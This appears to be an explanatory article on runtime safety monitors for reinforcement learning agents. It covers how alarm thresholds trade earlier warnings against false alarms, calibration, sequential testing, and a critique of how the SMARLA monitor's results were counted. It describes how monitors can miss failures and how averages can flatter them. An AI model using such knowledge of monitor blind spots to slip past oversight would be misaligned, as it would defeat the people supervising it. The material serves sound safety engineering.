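# Early warning against false alarms in monitoring reinforcement learning agents, and how the stakes of a deployment should set the alarm criterion

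## What a safety monitor does and the errors it can make

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Where a wrong action could hurt someone, as in driving or robotics, engineers can run a second program, called a safety monitor, alongside the agent. The monitor watches the agent and raises an alarm when it predicts that the agent will break a safety requirement, such as not hitting another car. The alarm triggers a safety mechanism, which may be an emergency stop, a simpler backup controller or a handover to a person. Someone has to decide how strong the signs of danger must be before the alarm goes off.

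*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) introduced a safety monitor of the same name. One example in the paper follows a simulated driving agent on a three-lane highway through an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end state. The agent moves to the rightmost lane, which earns it a small bonus, and speeds up to overtake. Then a slower car appears ahead in the same lane. The monitor's risk score, an estimate of the probability that the run will end in a collision, begins to rise at step 12 and passes 50% at step 14. The researchers let the simulation continue, and the agent hits the slower car.

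If an alarm could have braked the car, braking at step 12 would have left two more steps of road to slow down in than braking at step 14. But at step 12 the score has only started to climb, and a run that looks like this one can still end well, because the agent may brake or change lane by itself. A rule that brakes at every such sign will sometimes stop a car that was in no danger, with traffic behind it. Waiting until step 14 gives better evidence but leaves less distance to slow down in.

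### Why an agent that maximizes reward can still crash

At each step the agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward for it. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states that the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. On the highway the agent can move left, move right, accelerate, brake or stay idle. It earns 0.4 per step for a speed between 20 and 30, less outside that range, and 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane. A collision subtracts 10 from the reward and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 30 steps.

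Many agents also discount the future. They maximize

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from now on and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With steps of a tenth of a second, Murphy notes, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds. A crash 20 steps away then weighs 0.95²⁰, or some 36% of what an immediate one would.

The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of this sum if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. The highway agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. A monitor can use Q-values as indirect evidence of danger, but each one combines speed bonuses and collision penalties into a single number, so a low value may mean an imminent crash or slow traffic.

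The set-up penalizes collisions but does not forbid them, and an agent that maximizes an expected sum will risk any penalty if its probability is small enough. Suppose the agent can either stay behind a slow car or squeeze past it, and squeezing past earns 2 points more over the next 20 steps. (This example ignores discounting and uses the rewards as listed, before the researchers rescale them.) The agent can earn at most 0.5 points a step, so in a collision it would lose at most 10 points of future reward plus the penalty of 10. Squeezing past therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of a collision is below 2/20, or 10%. A penalty of 100 would lower the break-even risk to 2/110, a little under 2%, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

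In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings in wind. Although crashing earned a negative reward, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest path, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

Testing before deployment catches only some of these failures, because the agent can meet far more situations than anyone can test, and because an agent trained in a simulator may be deployed where conditions differ or change. Average performance can also hide failures. The highway agent drove without a collision for 29 of 30 steps on average, but of the 4,000 episodes that Zolfagharian and colleagues collected to train their monitor, 222 contained a collision, about one in eighteen.

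### From observation to alarm

At every step, a monitor takes in whatever it can observe of the agent (the state, the chosen action, the Q-values), computes a score from the episode so far, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is past the threshold, the monitor raises the alarm and the safety mechanism acts.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, give the alarm a compact definition. They monitor robot arms for failure at a task, which need not involve any danger, but the definition carries over. If s(t) is the score at step t and δ the threshold, the alarm time is

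T = the first t at which s(t) > δ

and T is infinite if the score never crosses. The word "first" matters. A single excursion above the threshold is enough to set off the mechanism, even if the score would have dropped back one step later.

The score means different things in different monitors. For the highway monitor, it is the probability that the whole episode turns out unsafe. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents whose score is the probability of a violation within the next h steps. The monitor in *ProbGuard* (2025), tested on autonomous driving and household robots, instead estimates the probability that the run stays safe and intervenes when this falls below a level the user has set. The score of Bhardwaj and colleagues measures how far the robot lags behind the usual progress of a successful run, so it isn't a probability. Interpreting a threshold of 0.3 therefore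 requires knowing what the score measures. For example, a 30% chance of a collision within five steps is much more urgent than a 30% chance at some point in the next hour.

Intervention mechanisms differ as much as the scores. For a robot arm, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a protective stop, which sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes, leaving the arm safe but its task unfinished. The options in *SafetyDrift* are milder. The monitor can block an action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or pause until a person approves. *SafetyDrift* also treats the threshold as a policy parameter for an operator to set. The threshold is one part of the decision criterion, the full alarm rule that specifies which score the monitor compares with which threshold, and when.

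### How a monitor differs from a shield

A monitor is easy to confuse with a shield, another device for keeping a learning agent safe at runtime. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one after it chooses. Either way, the shield deals with single actions and the agent continues its task after a correction, whereas a monitor's alarm typically ends the agent's control of the whole run.

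A deeper difference is that a monitor is meant to predict what this particular agent will do, while the probabilistic shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe evaluate an action by the safest behavior that could follow it. Such a shield classifies an action as safe if the agent, acting as cautiously as possible from then on, could keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a limit ε.

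In the highway example, if hard braking at step 13 would still avoid the crash, a shield would not interfere at step 12, because a safe action remains. A monitor trained on past episodes may have learned that this agent tends not to brake in such situations, and can raise the alarm while there is still ample opportunity to avoid the crash. Its prediction that the agent won't brake can also be wrong.

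The two devices need different ingredients. Engineers compute a shield in advance from a formal statement of the safety requirement and a model of the environment. In return they get a guarantee, though one that holds only relative to the model: if the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, or a vision system misreads an object, the shield gives no protection. A monitor of the highway kind needs no model of the environment. It needs a stock of past episodes labelled safe or unsafe, and it comes with error rates where the shield has its guarantee. (Probabilistic shields do share one problem with monitors. Someone must choose ε, and a strict choice restricts the agent more than a liberal one.)

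### Counting the errors

To count a monitor's errors one needs episodes in which nobody acts on the alarms. Once an emergency stop has ended a run, no one can tell whether the car would have crashed. For this reason Zolfagharian and colleagues let their test episodes play out to the end after the alarm. Imagine 1,000 such episodes, with invented counts that keep the arithmetic easy:

| How the episode ends | Alarm in time | Alarm too late | No alarm | Total |
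|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a violation | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Safely | 95 (at any step) | – | 855 | 950 |

The base rate, the share of episodes that end in a violation when nobody intervenes, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

The 95 alarms in safe episodes are false alarms. As a share of the 950 safe episodes they give the false positive rate, 10%.

In six episodes the violation came with no alarm. In four more the monitor correctly predicted the violation, but too late for any safety mechanism to prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge because past a certain point no braking will save it. That point is the last useful moment, the latest time at which the safety mechanism can still prevent the violation. An alarm after it counts as a miss, so this monitor misses 10 of 50 violations, or 20%. Counting only the violations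 with no earlier alarm would give 12%.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the violation it predicts. Researchers often report detection time instead, which is measured from the start of the episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues define theirs as an average over failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, which excludes the failures it missed. If a monitor is slow to detect hard cases, raising its threshold until it misses them can make this average look better.

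Precision is the share of alarms that a violation would follow if nobody intervened. The monitor in the table raised 139 alarms, and a violation followed 44 of them, which makes 32%. Nine in ten safe episodes pass without an alarm, and still about two alarms in three are false. There is no contradiction, because the false positive rate divides by safe episodes and precision divides by alarms. With b for the base rate, F for the false positive rate and D for the share of violations that any alarm precedes (here 88%),

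precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Precision therefore changes with the base rate b even when the monitor stays the same. If this monitor watched a safer agent, with violations in 0.5% of episodes instead of 5%, precision would fall to about 4%. The person answering the alarms would then see about 24 alarms for every real danger, even though the monitor's false positive rate would still be 10%.

The false positive rate can also be measured per step. Suppose each safe episode lasts 30 steps and the score stays above the threshold for three steps in each of the 95 false alarms. That makes 285 false steps out of 28,500, or 1%. The same monitor on the same episodes therefore has a false positive rate of 1% per step and 10% per episode, and quoting only the 1% makes it look better. The per-episode rate can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone. If false steps were equally likely throughout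 an episode and independent of earlier steps, a rate of 1% per step would cause a false alarm in 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of safe episodes. The table has only 10% because the false steps are clustered. Bhardwaj and colleagues score their monitors both ways, once on the highest score in each run and once on every step separately, and get different figures for the same monitor.

If an alarm ends the run, the operator cares about the false positive rate per episode, because a single false alarm loses the whole episode. From here on, "false positive rate" means the rate per episode unless otherwise stated.

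### Which alarm rule to choose

Bhardwaj and colleagues write the aim of monitoring as a sum to make as small as possible:

false positive rate + λ × detection time

They use it to compare ways of computing the score at a given threshold, but an operator with a finished monitor could use the same sum to compare thresholds. The factor λ then sets how much of a rise in the false positive rate the operator will accept to get the alarm one step sooner. The formula only requires that λ be greater than zero.

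The operator has to set the alarm criterion using information from outside the monitor, namely how much harm a false alarm and a missed violation would do where the agent works. A warehouse robot that stops for no reason delays a few parcels, while a car that brakes for no reason on a highway may cause a collision. The harm from a missed violation varies at least as widely, both in how severe it is and in how hard it is to avert or undo. Together, these two factors make up the criticality of the deployment. The problem is then which alarm rule the operator should choose for a given monitor, and how that choice should depend on criticality.

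## Why an earlier alarm is a less certain one

Operators have to weigh earlier warning against reliability, because an alarm ten steps before a collision is usually less reliable than an alarm one step before it. There are three reasons for this. The monitor has observed less of the episode. Some of the chance events that decide the outcome haven't happened yet. And because the monitor checks its score at every step, a safe episode has many opportunities to set off an alarm. These problems have different remedies. A better sensor helps when the monitor has observed too little, but it can't detect a gust of wind that hasn't started.

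### Missing observations and undecided events

In early classification of time series, a program has to classify a series of measurements before all of them have arrived. The problem arises in hospital emergency rooms and power grid control rooms, among other places (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, *Early Classification of Time Series*, 2024). Waiting for more measurements lowers the risk of a wrong classification but usually increases the harm from delay. Renault and colleagues cite a count in which 71% of the field's reference datasets contain series rescaled by their own overall mean and spread, which nobody can compute until the series ends. A program tested on such data may look better at early decisions than it will be in live use.

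A monitor can also lack information about the present. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, describe a plane that approaches a runway with vehicles on the ground and must keep a minimum distance from them. They define the risk as the probability of a violation within the next h steps, given the true course of events so far. The monitor has only noisy camera images. At best, it can average the risk over all the situations that could have produced those images, weighted by their likelihood. They point out that even this ideal monitor's estimate can be wrong. Perfect cameras would remove the need for averaging, but the risk would still be a probability, because a stationary vehicle may or may not pull out.

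As an invented example, suppose the highway agent is closing in on a slower car. In seven out of ten such cases the car leaves the lane, and in the other three the agent hits it. Until the other driver turns the wheel, the correct score is 30%, and more data or computing can't improve on it. A rule that fires at this point catches all three collisions but also raises seven false alarms. Waiting for the other driver's move avoids any mistakes, but it may leave too little road to brake.

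Before the first step, the monitor has no information that distinguishes one episode from another. If 10% of episodes end in a violation, the correct score is 10% for all of them, and an alarm rule applied at that point would stop either every episode or none. As observations come in, the average score over all episodes stays at 10%, but the individual scores spread out, and by the end each one is 0% or 100%. If p is the correct score, p(1 − p) measures the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Its average over episodes starts at 0.09, ends at zero and never rises in between. Uncertainty can still rise within a single episode, for example when the score climbs from 5% to 50%.

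Repeated checking adds to the problem, because a small false positive rate per step can grow into a large one per episode. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) describes the same problem for a monitor that checks a language model's output for invented claims, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A typical text has about 120 tokens, so keeping false alarms to 1% of clean texts requires a rate near 1 in 10,000 per token. A stricter rate per step requires a higher threshold, which delays the alarm when the danger is real.

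### A ceiling on false alarms

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold θ. If the score at every step equals the true probability of a violation, given everything the monitor has observed, there is a limit to how many false alarms repeated checking can cause.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 episodes end in a violation and θ is 25%. Every alarm comes when the risk is at least 25%, so on average at least one alarm in four precedes a violation. With 100 violations, there can be at most 400 alarms, and at most 300 of these are false, which is 33% of the 900 safe episodes.

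The general argument has the same steps. Let b be the base rate and A the share of episodes with an alarm. At least θA of all episodes have an alarm and end in a violation, and this can't exceed b, so A is at most b/θ. At most a fraction 1 − θ of the alarms are false. Dividing the false alarms by the share of safe episodes, 1 − b, gives

false positive rate ≤ b(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − b))

For a base rate of 10%:

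| Threshold θ | Most alarms per 1,000 episodes | Most false alarms | Ceiling on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 | 300 | 33% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 11% |
| 75% | 133 | 33 | 4% |

The ceiling is the odds of a violation at the start of the episode divided by the odds at the threshold. With a base rate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and a threshold of 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the ceiling is one ninth. It is the same whether the monitor checks 30 times or 30,000, because the formula doesn't include the number of steps. It also holds for a score that gives the probability of a violation within the next h steps, since any such violation is also a violation in the episode.

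The actual false positive rate can be much lower. It reaches the ceiling only if the score is exactly θ at every alarm and an alarm precedes every violation. A score that jumps from 5% to 95% in one step causes few false alarms at any of the three thresholds. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) applies similar reasoning to the related problem of detecting a change in a stream of measurements. If a program raises the alarm once the probability that a change has occurred reaches 90%, at most 10% of alarms can be false. In the paper's simulation, about 6% were false, because the probability tended to overshoot the threshold.

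All this assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that a violation follows in 30% of the cases where the score is 30%, and likewise for other scores. If the score is 50% when the true risk is 25%, the ceiling on false alarms is 33%, not 11%. Some monitors overestimate risk on purpose. Skurka and colleagues' monitor uses the highest risk among all the models that fit its estimates. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the alarm threshold no longer implies a ceiling on false alarms.

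Calibration also has to hold at the moment of the alarm, and the usual check, which pools all steps, can miss a failure there. For example, ten of 100 episodes might end in a violation. If the score is 50% for nine steps in each of those ten, and for three steps in each of 30 safe episodes, then 90 steps at that score precede a violation and 90 don't, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But the monitor raises one alarm in each of these 40 episodes, and only ten are right. Its false positive rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%, three times the supposed ceiling. Each dangerous episode contributes more steps than a safe one, so it has more weight in the pooled check than among the alarms. Anyone who wants to rely on the ceiling should therefore check calibration on the scores at first crossing.

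### The ideal score is a value function

The ideal score for a monitor is a value function, which gives the expected sum of future rewards from a given situation if the agent keeps following its policy. Suppose an engineer leaves the agent unchanged but defines a separate reward for the monitor, with 1 for a violation that ends the episode and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the expected sum of this reward is the probability of a violation, which is what the monitor should report.

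The agent's own Q-values are a poor substitute for the ideal score because they also include speed bonuses. The ideal score is specific to one policy, so retraining the agent changes the score even in situations that look identical.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, proved a version of this result and built a training method on it. They predict whether a robot will succeed at its task and grade each prediction with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The expected squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome given what has happened so far. Because the outcome is 0 or 1, this average is the probability of success, and hence a value function.

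An earlier failure detector called SAFE learns by comparing its score at each step with the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used temporal-difference learning instead, a standard method for estimating value functions. If a forecast is correct, it equals the average of the forecasts one step later, so the method pulls the score at each step toward the score at the next step and compares only the last one with the outcome. For an episode of T steps with prediction f(t) and outcome y, training minimizes

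Σ (f(t) − f(t+1))² + (f(T) − y)²

where the sum runs over all steps before the last. The f(t+1) terms come from an older copy of the network, which keeps training stable.

The researchers tested this on four models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, using simulated tasks and recordings from two kinds of real robot arm. On tasks absent from training, it lowered the Brier score of one version of SAFE in five of six settings, for example from 0.213 to 0.153 on one of the real arms, and made the score slightly worse in the sixth. (Always answering 50% scores 0.25.) With a simpler network, the gains were small. A detector that received only the model's action probabilities also did well on the simulated tasks, which is useful to an operator without access to the model's internals.

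Early in an episode, though, temporal-difference training did only about as well as conventional training. The Brier scores of all methods fell as episodes went on, as one would expect if early predictions suffer mainly from missing information, although the experiment can't rule out that a different kind of detector would have found more in the early steps. The detectors were also predicting task failures, not safety violations. Their calibration did not transfer from simulation to a real robot arm, where a detector trained on simulated tasks had a Brier score of 0.413, much worse than always answering 50%.

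### How much evidence an alarm takes

The ceiling limits false alarms but does not indicate how long a dangerous episode will take to reach the threshold. Estimating that time requires the theory of sequential testing, which *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945.

Suppose an episode is either safe or dangerous from the start, and the monitor has to determine which. Each observation is more likely in one kind of episode than in the other. At each step, Wald's test divides the observation's probability in a dangerous episode by its probability in a safe one, and adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The total measures evidence in nats, so an observation that is twice as likely in a dangerous episode adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The monitor raises the alarm if the total reaches an upper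 limit, and classifies the episode as safe and stops testing if the total falls to a lower limit.

The upper limit determines the rate of false alarms. A sequence of observations that reaches a ratio of 100 is at least 100 times less likely in a safe episode than in a dangerous one, so at most 1% of safe episodes can ever reach it. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the monitor therefore needs ln(1/α) nats of evidence. If a dangerous episode supplies I nats per step on average, the alarm takes roughly

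ln(1/α) / I steps

At 0.1 nats of evidence per step, the monitor needs about 23 steps to raise an alarm with a false positive rate of 10%, 46 steps for 1% and 69 steps for 0.1%. Every tenfold reduction in false alarms adds another 23 steps. If a dangerous episode ends in a crash at step 50, the 10% rule gives 27 steps of warning on average and the 1% rule gives four. The 0.1% rule would typically need 19 more steps than the episode has. Statisticians call the wait before an alarm detection delay. In most of their applications a late alarm is still useful, but for a safety monitor it may count as a miss.

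Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the episode is safe or dangerous. In that case, a monitor that uses this test can raise alarms earlier on average only by accepting more errors.

Most dangerous episodes start out normally and go wrong at some unknown step. For this case, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which adds up the same evidence but never lets the total W drop below zero:

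W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + evidence at step t)

Without the reset, a long uneventful stretch would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a new danger would have to cancel that total before it could raise an alarm. Gary Lorden later showed that as false alarms become rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about ln(γ)/I, which CUSUM achieves. Here γ is the average number of steps between false alarms in normal operation.

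Not knowing when the danger begins makes the alarm slower. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. False alarms then have to be about 10,000 steps apart. With 0.1 nats per step, the formula gives a delay of 92 steps, twice the 46 steps of Wald's test. The additional 46 steps are needed because the danger could begin at any of the 100 steps.

A simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee shows this logarithmic relationship. The mean of normally distributed measurements shifted by one standard deviation, which supplied 0.5 nats of information per step. As the probability of a false alarm fell from 5.9% to 0.56% and then to 0.056%, the average delay rose from 8.9 steps to 13.9 and then to 18.6, or about five steps for each tenfold reduction. In another example, the mean shifted by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which supplied a hundredth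 as much information per step. Detection took about 500 steps in the run they plotted.

These formulas assume independent observations with known distributions. Consecutive camera frames from a moving robot resemble each other, so 30 frames contain less evidence than 30 independent measurements would. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, the logarithmic law still holds under such dependence if the average evidence per step converges to a stable value. But it may not converge before a collision, since the first signs of danger are often weak and the last ones strong. The shape of the relationship is therefore more reliable than the exact number of steps.

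### Improving the monitor or moving its threshold

An operator can try to change the delay, ln(1/α)/I, in two ways. Moving the threshold changes α, giving either fewer false alarms and later warnings or more false alarms and earlier warnings. Improving the monitor raises I, the evidence it gains per step. If better features double I from 0.1 to 0.2 nats per step, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate needs 23 steps instead of 46. Alternatively, the operator can keep the 46 steps and cut the false positive rate to 0.01%, or improve both by smaller amounts.

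Itkin compared several detectors at the same rate of false alarms, so the faster ones did not gain their speed by tolerating more false alarms. A simple linear score took 31 tokens on average to react to an invented claim. A more flexible score, still computed from one token at a time, took 18. Detectors that also accumulated evidence from earlier tokens took 11 to 13. The gain is smaller than these averages suggest, because they cover only the claims that a detector caught, and every detector missed more than two thirds of the invented claims. With the misses taken into account, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

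Recalibrating a score does not count as an improvement in this sense, because it gives the monitor no new information. If every score of 40% becomes 20% and the threshold also moves from 40% to 20%, the alarms go off at the same steps. Recalibration does let the operator read the threshold as a probability, which the ceiling on false alarms requires.

How much improvement is possible depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If a truck hides the slow car from the monitor's camera, a radar that detects the car can give an earlier alarm with fewer errors of both kinds. Knowing how the system behaves can also help. Skurka and colleagues report that monitors built on a learned model of the system outperform monitors trained directly on the same amount of data. In a closed warehouse with no people and an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation, a good view of the present is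 almost enough to predict the outcome, so the correct score moves close to 0 or 1 early and the choice of threshold hardly matters. On a public road, the outcome also depends on what other drivers do next, so some of the trade-off will remain however good the monitor is.

Suppose a supplier announces that a new version of its monitor warns five steps earlier. Lowering the old version's threshold would have given earlier alarms too. To tell whether the monitor has improved, the operator has to compare both versions on the same episodes at the same false positive rate, and count the violations each one missed.

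## How to measure the trade-off on a given agent

Theory describes the general trade-off between warning time and false alarms, but an operator choosing an alarm rule needs numbers for a specific agent and monitor, which have to come from test episodes. SMARLA, the monitor in the highway example, illustrates this. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zolfagharian and colleagues compared several alarm rules on the same episodes and reported enough detail for a reader to check the conclusions. Some of these conclusions hold up, while others result from how the researchers counted.

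### From Q-values to a risk score

SMARLA monitors the agent using only its Q-values, one for each available action. At every step, it divides each Q-value by a fixed bucket width d and rounds up, then groups states whose rounded numbers all match. Suppose d is 0.2 and the agent can only brake or accelerate. A state with Q-values of 0.53 and 0.71 becomes (3, 4), and so does a state with 0.58 and 0.79. A state with 0.53 and 0.83 becomes (3, 5), so it falls in a different group. On the highway, this grouping reduces 115,730 different states to 136 groups.

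The monitor then keeps a list with one entry per group, which is 1 if the episode has visited that group and 0 if it hasn't. The list doesn't record the order of the visits or how often each group was visited, though Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried a variant that counts visits. The monitor leaves out any group that never occurred in training. They considered stopping the run when the agent entered such a group, but they saw few of these cases and found that the known groups were usually enough for a correct prediction.

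A random forest turns the list into a score. It consists of many decision trees. Each tree works through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the episode has visited group 17, and then classifies the episode as safe or unsafe. Every tree is trained on a different random sample of the training episodes, so their results sometimes differ. If 40 of 100 trees classify the episode as unsafe, the score is 40%.

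Around this average, SMARLA computes a 95% confidence interval,

mean ± 1.96 × σ / √m

where m is the number of trees and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. This allows three alarm rules. The monitor can raise the alarm when the upper bound of the interval reaches 50%, when the mean does, or when the lower bound does.

One weakness is that the forest is trained on complete episodes but has to score incomplete ones at runtime. A safe highway episode lasts 30 steps, while the collisions that SMARLA caught came after about seven steps on average. A complete safe episode therefore has time to visit more groups than a complete unsafe one, and the forest can learn to associate a short list of visited groups with a collision. But every episode has a short list in its first few steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues found a similar problem with the variant that counts visits. With wide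 buckets, the score began above the alarm threshold and fell as safe episodes went on, so they ruled out those bucket widths. A milder form of the problem may remain in the monitor they tested.

Training on episodes cut off at various steps would address the mismatch. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested a related remedy on robot arms. From each failed run, they used only the part before the failure to train their monitor, because the later part shows a run that has already failed rather than one about to fail. On a simulated benchmark with more than 200 tasks, the monitor caught fewer failures early when they trained it on other parts of the failed runs instead.

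### What the three rules cost

Besides the highway, Zolfagharian and colleagues used two small textbook problems. In Cart-Pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and a safety violation occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. In Mountain-Car, a car with a weak engine rocks back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right, and a violation occurs when it crosses the left edge of the track. Episodes in both last at most 200 steps.

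For each task the researchers recorded 1,000 complete test episodes. There were 99 violations in Cart-Pole, 132 in Mountain-Car and 59 on the highway. The alarm steps and remaining steps below are averages over the violations that each rule flagged:

| Task | Rule | False alarms | Alarm step | Steps left | Share of episode left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper bound | 11 | 41.4 | 104.5 | 71% |
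| | Mean | 2 | 48.8 | 96.5 | 67% |
| | Lower bound | 0 | 56.9 | 83.4 | 61% |
| Mountain-Car | Upper bound | 2 | 21.0 | 74.2 | 77% |
| | Mean | 1 | 32.5 | 62.7 | 65% |
| | Lower bound | 1 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 53% |
| Highway | Upper bound | 46 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 45% |
| | Mean | 40 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 43% |
| | Lower bound | 38 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Highway, counting visits | Upper bound | 67 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 44% |
| | Mean | 51 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 38% |
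| | Lower bound | 39 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 32% |

In Cart-Pole, the upper-bound rule warned about 16 steps earlier than the lower-bound rule, but with 11 false alarms in 901 safe episodes. In Mountain-Car, it warned 23 steps earlier with one extra false alarm, and one extra false alarm could easily be chance. On the highway, the choice of rule made little difference to the warning time or the number of false alarms. The percentages in the last column can mislead, because 45% of an episode is over 100 steps in a long episode and three steps in a short one. Whether three steps are enough warning depends on the safety mechanism.

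Zolfagharian and colleagues then changed the threshold from 50% to 25% and 75% under each of the three rules. In all tasks, the lower threshold gave earlier alarms and fewer misses but more false alarms, and the higher threshold did the opposite. They recommend a value near 50% as balanced, but note that the right choice depends on how critical the agent is and that operators should test several thresholds on episodes from their own deployment. "Balanced" here refers to the number of errors of each kind and doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

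### One threshold under three names

The three rules look like different ways to treat uncertainty. To see what they do in practice, suppose that each tree votes either 0 or 1. If a share p of the trees votes "unsafe", the standard deviation of the votes is √(p(1 − p)), so the mean alone determines the interval. The upper bound reaches 50% when

p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m) = 0.5

With 100 trees, the solution is p = 40%, so the upper-bound rule at 50% raises exactly the same alarms as a 40% threshold on the mean. The lower-bound rule is equivalent to a 60% threshold, so comparing the three rules amounts to comparing three thresholds on the mean.

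These equivalent thresholds depend on the size of the forest. They are 32% and 68% with 25 trees, 45% and 55% with 400 trees, and 49% and 51% with 10,000 trees, where the three rules are nearly the same. A larger forest is trained on the same 222 collisions, so it adds no evidence about the road. The interval measures how much the average would change if someone grew another forest of the same size from the same data. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few collisions to learn from, so it doesn't support Zolfagharian and colleagues' interpretation of it as a range that very probably contains the actual risk of a violation.

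If the trees report probabilities instead of votes, their disagreement can vary between episodes with the same mean, so the equivalent threshold moves a little from case to case. The paper describes the trees both ways. It also prints the formula for the bounds once with the factor 1.96 and once without it, and does not give the number of trees, so a reader can't work out which thresholds the three rules correspond to in its experiments. In practice, an operator can vary the threshold on the mean over its whole range, which covers all three rules and everything between them.

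### Why the strictest rule looks fastest

In any single episode, the lower-bound rule can't raise an alarm before the upper-bound rule, because the lower bound can reach 50% only if the upper bound is already there. Yet on the highway, the lower-bound rule raised its alarms after 3.6 steps on average and the upper-bound rule after 4.0, which makes the stricter rule seem faster as well as more reliable.

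Each rule's average alarm time leaves out the collisions that the rule missed, so the averages cover different collisions. With three collisions, for example, a lenient rule might raise the alarm at steps 2, 3 and 10, for an average of 5. A strict rule might raise it at steps 3 and 4 and miss the third collision. Its average would be 3.5, which is earlier than the lenient rule's, even though the strict rule did worse on every collision.

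The table can be used to check for this, because the alarm step plus the steps left is the length of the episode, and the average length of a fixed set of episodes can't depend on the alarm rule. In Mountain-Car the sum is 95.2 under all three rules, as it should be if each rule flagged the same 132 violations. On the highway it falls from 7.1 under the upper-bound rule to 6.6 under the lower-bound rule, so the stricter rule must have missed some of the collisions in longer episodes. The sum also falls in Cart-Pole, from 146 to 140.

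The variant that counts visits looks slower than the original for a similar reason. Its alarms came after 6.2 steps instead of 4.0, but those episodes lasted about 10 steps, so it probably caught later collisions that the original missed. It was also more accurate late in the episode. However, it raised 67 false alarms under the upper-bound rule, compared with 46 for the original, so the richer list did not improve results on every measure.

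Newer work has the same problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues set several robot monitors to a false positive rate of 5% and recorded what share of the failures each had caught by a given point in the episode:

| Monitor | By 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average alarm time (share of episode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
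| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
| Robometer, without extra training | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 |

The shares of failures caught are much harder to misread than the average warning time in the last column, because they are calculated over all failures, including the ones a monitor never flagged. Robometer, a large model that estimates progress from video, and the simple version of SAFE had both caught 8% of the failures by the middle of the episode. By the three-quarter mark, SAFE had caught about twice as many as Robometer. SAFE's average is later only because it went on to catch many more failures near the end.

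### Accuracy at a given step

Under the upper-bound rule, SMARLA caught 40 of the 59 highway collisions and raised 46 false alarms, a precision of about 47% (40 of 86 alarms). Even if it had caught all 59 collisions with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been only 56%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues report an accuracy of about 97% from step 15 onward. High accuracy is easy to reach here because 941 of the 1,000 episodes were safe, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 94.1% of the time. With 19 misses and 46 false alarms, SMARLA was right in 93.5% of episodes, slightly less often than that monitor would be.

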